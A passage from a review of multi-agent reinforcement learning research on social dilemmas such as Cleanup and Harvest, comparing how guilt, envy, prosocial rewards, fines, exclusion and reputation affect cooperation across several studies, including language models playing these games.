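Hughes and colleagues mainly emphasize that agents cooperate by acting in Cleanup and by holding back in Harvest. Payoffs alone don't distinguish the games, since agents had to give others' rewards about the same weight in both. But a cleaner's work lasts whatever the others do, while any agent can eat an apple that another has spared.

The most direct evidence comes from agents with no social reward. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models play versions of both games with random maps and partly hidden rules. In the cleaning game, the models had to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. In the harvesting game, the value and regrowth of an apple depended on its colour and ripeness. Groups of five played five trials on the same map and kept notes from one trial to the next.

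When five different models played the cleaning game together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even though two of the others almost stopped. The group ate more apples than any team of identical models except a team of five Claudes. Because it kept cleaning, Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself.

In the harvesting game, Claude gave up on restraint, writing in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others". The orchard ran out as fast as it did for teams of the other models. The experiment used only three random seeds, but these models could read the basic rules and reason about them, so the contrast doesn't depend on slow trial-and-error learning.

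A preference that changes only its owner's behaviour should therefore do better in Cleanup, and one that leads an agent to act on its rivals should do better in Harvest. Envy fits this prediction, because one envious agent with a fining beam was enough to sustain cooperation in Harvest in a 2018 study. Guilt fits less well, because most of the group needed to have it in Cleanup, even though two cleaners supplied the whole group. A prosocial reward can work in both games if every agent has it, because no agent is then eager to eat what the others leave.

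### What agents learn first

Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt works if agents first learn to cooperate, and that envy works if agents first learn to defect. They expect agents to learn cooperation first in Cleanup and defection first in Harvest.

The pairs that Wei and colleagues trained in Harvest did not follow that order, and neither did a group of selfish agents that Perolat and colleagues trained. For about 900 episodes, the selfish agents wandered around, ate the apples they came across and left the orchard full. Then they became good at picking, and their harvest fell to less than half of what they had eaten when moving at random. At that low point, the orchard was bare about halfway through the episode.

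Whether agents earn anything before they cooperate seems to be a more useful distinction. In Harvest, agents earn rewards from the first step. In a Cleanup game that starts with a dirty river, they earn nothing until somebody cleans, so until then there are no earnings to compare when calculating guilt and envy. Agents can receive the influence reward earlier because it depends on movements rather than apples.

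A later failure in Cleanup may be partly of this kind. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained groups of four agents with guilt and envy. Two agents always started near the waste and two near the orchard. Over four runs, the inequity-averse groups failed to learn to cooperate, much like selfish groups, while groups that learned from the average reward succeeded. In Harvest, inequity-averse groups improved only marginally. Kim and Sycara conclude that methods relying heavily on an agent's own reward fail in Cleanup because the game requires a collective reward.

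That contradicts the 2018 result, but the two studies may have used different penalties. Kim and Sycara's published formula compares rewards at a single step, without smoothing, and they don't report the weights. If their program follows that formula, eating one apple reduces an agent's reward by at most β through guilt. With a smoothing factor of 0.975, the total reduction can be up to 40 times as large. The envy penalty would also discourage cleaning. At the 2018 weight of 5, an agent in a group of four would lose about 1.7 points each time another agent ate an apple and it did not. The failure is therefore good evidence that inequity aversion is fragile in Cleanup, but weaker evidence that the smoothed version doesn't work there.

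### Unequal roles

In Cleanup, some agents have to clean the river while others eat apples in the orchard. A prosocial reward doesn't penalize this split and tends to make it permanent. In the seven-agent groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained with a prosocial reward, two agents earned nothing and the other five earned between about 400 and 570 points each. Guilt, envy and a 45° SVO target all penalize the gap in earnings between cleaners and eaters, so they should work less well in dilemmas that require this split.

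But the same agents do not have to clean all the time. Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, computes two updates for each agent, one to raise the agent's own return and one to raise the group's average. If they conflict, the agent uses the update for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. In Cleanup, groups trained with FCGrad earned about as much as groups trained on the average reward and shared the apples far more evenly. With the average reward, a small difference in starting position was apparently enough to fix the roles. An agent that started near the orchard monopolised the apples, and one that started near the waste did much of the cleaning.

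Escape Room makes the roles harder to share, since three agents must pull the lever while two leave. Mohamed and colleagues spread this burden with their record of past returns, but only when they waited to switch it on until some agent averaged more than two points per episode. When they used it from the start, it reduced the reward of the first agent that earned anything, and cooperation never formed. In Clean Up, none of the 24 versions they tried passed their selection test. A concern for fairness across episodes may therefore suit a task that agents can take turns doing, once they have learned to do it.

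### Whether harm shows in the agents' earnings

Guilt only arises when one agent earns more reward than another. Taking something from another agent creates this gap immediately. Free-riding in Cleanup creates it only after apples have grown, and overharvesting may never create it if all agents overharvest equally.

Kim and Sycara measured inequality in three games that cover these cases. The third, Unfair Coins, uses the Coin Game's usual scoring, but 15 of every 16 coins are green, so the green agent has far more chances to collect coins of its own color. The table shows their Gini coefficients converted to the equality score.

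| Equality | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Guilt and envy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Average reward | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| FCGrad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Unfair Coins, taking the other agent's coin immediately puts the taker 3 points further ahead, and inequity aversion removed most of the inequality. In Harvest, selfish agents were already fairly equal, so there was little inequality for guilt to correct. This supports the explanation that guilt is weak in Harvest because the inequality that triggers it is mostly missing.

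Cleanup shows that a gap is not enough. Selfish groups there were as unequal as in Unfair Coins, but the penalties changed nothing. An agent can leave a coin alone by accident and find that its penalty is smaller. To get the same relief in Cleanup by helping, it has to walk to the river, clean, and wait for others to eat. (The scores for Cleanup also mean less, because groups that failed to cooperate earned little.)

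A prosocial reward doesn't depend on inequality between agents. When five agents strip an orchard together, each one's reward falls along with the others' harvest, although the loss comes late. Timing also matters for guilt and envy, as the delay test showed, but even a prompt signal of inequality can't help when the agents are all doing equally badly.

### Fines and exclusion

In the 2017 version of Harvest, the beam removes the agent it hits from play, while in the 2018 version it takes points from that agent.

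| | Fine | Time-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the user | 1 point | Time spent chasing and aiming |
| Effect on the target | Loses 50 points | Leaves the game for 25 steps |
| Apples the target would have eaten | It can go on eating them | They stay on the trees for a while |
| Target's reward record, if it was 10 | −40 at once | About 5.3 after 25 steps |

The last row assumes a smoothing factor of 0.975. Either beam can reduce an agent's envy, but only the time-out directly reduces the number of agents picking apples. A fine protects the orchard only if the target learns to behave differently.

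Perolat and colleagues found that selfish agents could learn to use time-outs well enough to save the orchard. From about episode 1,500, agents began to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later also when apples were plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Each agent still ate what it could, but fewer were in play at once. If each agent in a group of twelve spends 50 steps in the game between 25-step time-outs, an average of only eight are picking at any moment.

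In a version of the game without the beam, agents frequently emptied the orchard before the episode ended. This is one of the few tests that change a single feature, and it suggests that being able to exclude others contributes a lot to the recovery. In another version, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept apples growing there and ate more than the others, who depleted most of the rest of the map. An agent that can keep others out bears the losses from its own overharvesting, just as a lone agent does.

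Walls made it easier for agents to keep others out. Perolat and colleagues compared three maps with the same apples in the same places. Each region had one entrance on the first map and three on the second, and the third map had no walls. Earnings were less equal where regions were easier to defend. After long training, an agent always earned more by using the beam than by not using it, but the group earned most when seven agents didn't use it. Self-interest therefore leads to more exclusion than is good for the group.

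Exclusion doesn't always restore a falling harvest. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) trained ten selfish agents in another version of Harvest with a time-out beam. Their harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent, then fell to about 50 and did not recover. The average step at which they ate an apple fell from 480 to 260. Both studies used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, so the algorithm is not an obvious cause of the different results, but the code, group size and field of view all differed.

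The main danger with fines is that agents fire at one another instead of at those doing the damage. Hughes and colleagues expected that fear of retaliation would keep the agents policing the group from firing at each other. But inequity-averse groups lost heavily in later Harvest runs, which suggests that this fear doesn't reliably stop them.

Returns can also collapse without envy. When Mohamed and colleagues gave seven agents a prosocial reward calculated from estimated rewards, the average return in Harvest was −1,604, although prosocial agents have no reason to fire. Poor estimates or unstable learning are more likely causes. A time-out beam would at least have prevented the 51-point loss from each mistaken shot.

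### Group size

Adding agents to Harvest increases the pressure on the same apples, as seen when selfish groups collapsed at five agents. Social rewards don't remove this pressure. Of the methods with a social term that Mohamed and colleagues tested with nine agents, all but SVO in the policy update ended with a negative return.

In Cleanup, a few cleaners can supply a larger number of eaters. The prosocial groups of three, five and seven earned about 337, 306 and 373 points per agent. Hughes and colleagues warn that learning from a joint reward gets harder as groups grow, because each agent receives more reward that it did nothing to produce. The prosocial groups showed no such decline up to seven agents. But Mohamed and colleagues chose new weights for each group size, so size was not the only thing that changed. Inequity aversion worked less well in larger groups, for reasons that are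 less clear.

### What agents know about each other

Wu and Silva tested a reputation-based social reward in Harvest and varied only how far information travelled. An agent loses reputation if another agent sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, sees it where no apples are left, or sees it fire at an agent in good standing. It gains reputation if another agent sees it next to one of the last apples but not eating it. Each agent receives its own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as an extra reward at every step.

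Agents either kept their opinions to themselves, shared them with agents within five cells, or shared them with everyone. In all three cases they ate more than 110 apples each, over twice as many as without reputation, and fired at each other less. The more widely agents shared their opinions, the later in the episode they ate their apples. Sharing with everyone also made earnings less equal, perhaps because a bad reputation exposed an agent to repeated time-outs.

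A reward for visible conduct can therefore work in Harvest as well as in Cleanup, if the designer chooses which conduct to count. Agents have an obvious way to cheat, by hovering beside a last apple to collect credit, but the harvest still increased greatly. The reward was also very strong, since a perfect reputation earns as much at every step as eating an apple. Because Wu and Silva introduced all the rules together, it is unclear whether sparing apples, avoiding empty areas or firing less contributed most to the gain.

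In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, how far opinions spread made little difference. The agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds at each distance tested. They played in random groups of five, so each agent soon saw first-hand how most of the others behaved. Shared information seems to matter more when agents can damage a resource without others seeing.

The effect of limited sight depends on the agents' social preferences. When agents in Clean Up saw only a 15-by-15 window, groups with a prosocial reward and access to true rewards earned about 1,900 points, over three times as much as inequity-averse groups.

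Agents can learn the rules of a dilemma without learning to cooperate. In *OpenSocialJax*, the models kept learning which apples were worth most through all five trials, but most of them didn't make the orchard last longer. Teams of Claude kept it alive longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, they wrote in nearly all of their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because others would take the apples. To hold back, these agents needed some reason to expect that the others would too.

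### The features side by side

The table shows how each feature should affect a preference. SVO at 45° is grouped with guilt because both aim at equality. SVO well above 45° is closer to a prosocial reward.

| Feature of the dilemma | Guilt, SVO at 45° | Envy | Prosocial reward, high SVO | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can undo one agent's cooperation | Weak unless nearly all have it | Strong if it leads to well-aimed punishment | Works if nearly all have it | Unclear |
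| No rewards until somebody cooperates | No reason to start | No reason to start | Weak at first; high SVO may help | Can help exploration |
| Agents must take different roles | Hurts if roles last | Hurts those who do the work | Helps the total, often leaves some with nothing | May help agents coordinate |
| Harm leaves everyone equal | No signal | No signal | Signal, but late | No signal |
| Agents can fine each other | Little direct effect | Can deter, can start mass fining | No motive to fine | May reward driving others away |
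| Agents can exclude each other | Little direct effect | Probably cheaper than fines | Little motive to exclude | May reward exclusion |
| The group grows | Mixed results | More risk of fighting | Helps in Cleanup, can fail in Harvest | Not tested here |
| Agents see only part of the map | Comparisons can mislead | Comparisons can mislead | Fairly robust | Can encourage crowding |

The rows on undoing cooperation and on equal harm have the best support, because they explain results from several kinds of agent. The row on starting without rewards is plausible, but the effect can depend on implementation details, such as the angle an SVO program assigns when no agent has earned anything. The entries on exclusion are mostly inferences from what the beam does.

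### A prediction for cooperative mining

The table was built without using Coop Mining, the SocialJax game in which agents mine iron alone for 1 point or gold together for 8 points each. The earlier runs in that game tested prosocial rewards and SVO, but not guilt, envy or influence.

Agents in this game earn something from the start, and partners have equal roles. Two agents that mine only iron also earn the same amount, so there is almost no inequality to trigger guilt. Suppose an agent that tries for gold alone gets nothing while the other gets 1 point from iron. A selfish agent should try for gold if the chance that the other joins it is above 12.5%. A guilt weight of 0.5 lowers this threshold only to 11.8%. An envy weight of 5 raises it to 46%, because envy penalizes the agent for earning less than the other.

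The table therefore implies that guilt should leave the return close to the selfish level of 446 and that envy should lower it. Influence should raise it, since an agent that goes to the gold can draw a partner there. If guilt alone raised the return above 700, as a small prosocial weight did, the idea that guilt needs visible inequality would be wrong, or at least incomplete. If envy did so without punishment, the account of envy would be wrong too.

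By the same arithmetic, a prosocial weight of 0.25 lowers the required chance only to 10%, yet it raised the return by 63% in the SocialJax runs. The incentives in a two-player table explain why the return rose, but not why it rose so much. How the agents learned must also have mattered, and it could make the prediction for guilt wrong too.

### Differences between the experiments

The differences attributed to these features may instead come from how researchers ran the experiments. Inequity aversion is the best case for checking this because several groups have tested it.

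| Study | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | Guilt helped a lot | Envy helped a lot, guilt slightly |
| Wei and colleagues | More equality, no more cleaning | Slightly lower return |
| Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi | Guilt did slightly worse than selfishness | Guilt did worse than selfishness |
| Kim and Sycara | Failed | Marginal gain |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Nearly four times the selfish return | Mass fining or almost no harvest |
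| Demir and colleagues | – | Helped, with a time-out beam |

The well-known contrast between guilt and envy comes from a single 2018 study. It used the same algorithm in both games, so the algorithm alone can't explain the contrast. None of the later studies tests each penalty separately in both games, and their results are mixed. Even a theory that fully explained the 2018 pattern would leave most of the results in this table unexplained.

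Tuning can decide whether agents succeed. Mohamed and colleagues gave selfish agents a memory and chose their setting from two tuning runs. With that setting, the agents earned three apples in Clean Up, compared with 248 for selfish agents without memory that saw the whole map. In Harvest, some inequity-averse agents with memory ended up in beam fights at the lower of two exploration settings. In Escape Room with five or more agents, only two or three of the 16 variants that used estimated rewards came close to the best possible score.

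Most of the studies used between three and ten runs per condition, which makes it hard to rank methods. Mohamed and colleagues chose one SVO setting in Clean Up because it gave the best collective return in tuning, and another because it gave the best Nash welfare. In the final runs, the setting chosen for Nash welfare earned more points in total (1,710 against 1,405), but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

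**The choice of measure** also affects the ranking. In Clean Up, the prosocial reward beats inequity aversion on collective return but loses on Nash welfare. In Harvest, agents in the settings with the best Nash welfare often harvested no more than selfish agents did, and all ended up equally poor. The claim that a prosocial reward works in both games is much better supported than the contrast between guilt and envy, because it holds across different maps and implementations. But it refers only to collective return, and in some of those groups one or more agents got almost nothing.

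Maps and algorithms also vary, and researchers rarely change them one at a time. Perolat and colleagues varied the beam and the walls separately, but their agents had no social preferences. None of the studies in the table compares social rewards across versions of Harvest that differ only in how fast apples regrow, or versions of Cleanup that differ only in how dirty the river is at the start. Starting with a cleaner river would be an especially useful test of guilt. If groups with a guilt penalty learned to keep a clean river clean but never learned to clean a dirty one, the difficulty would be getting started. If they failed at both, the penalty itself would be the more likely problem.
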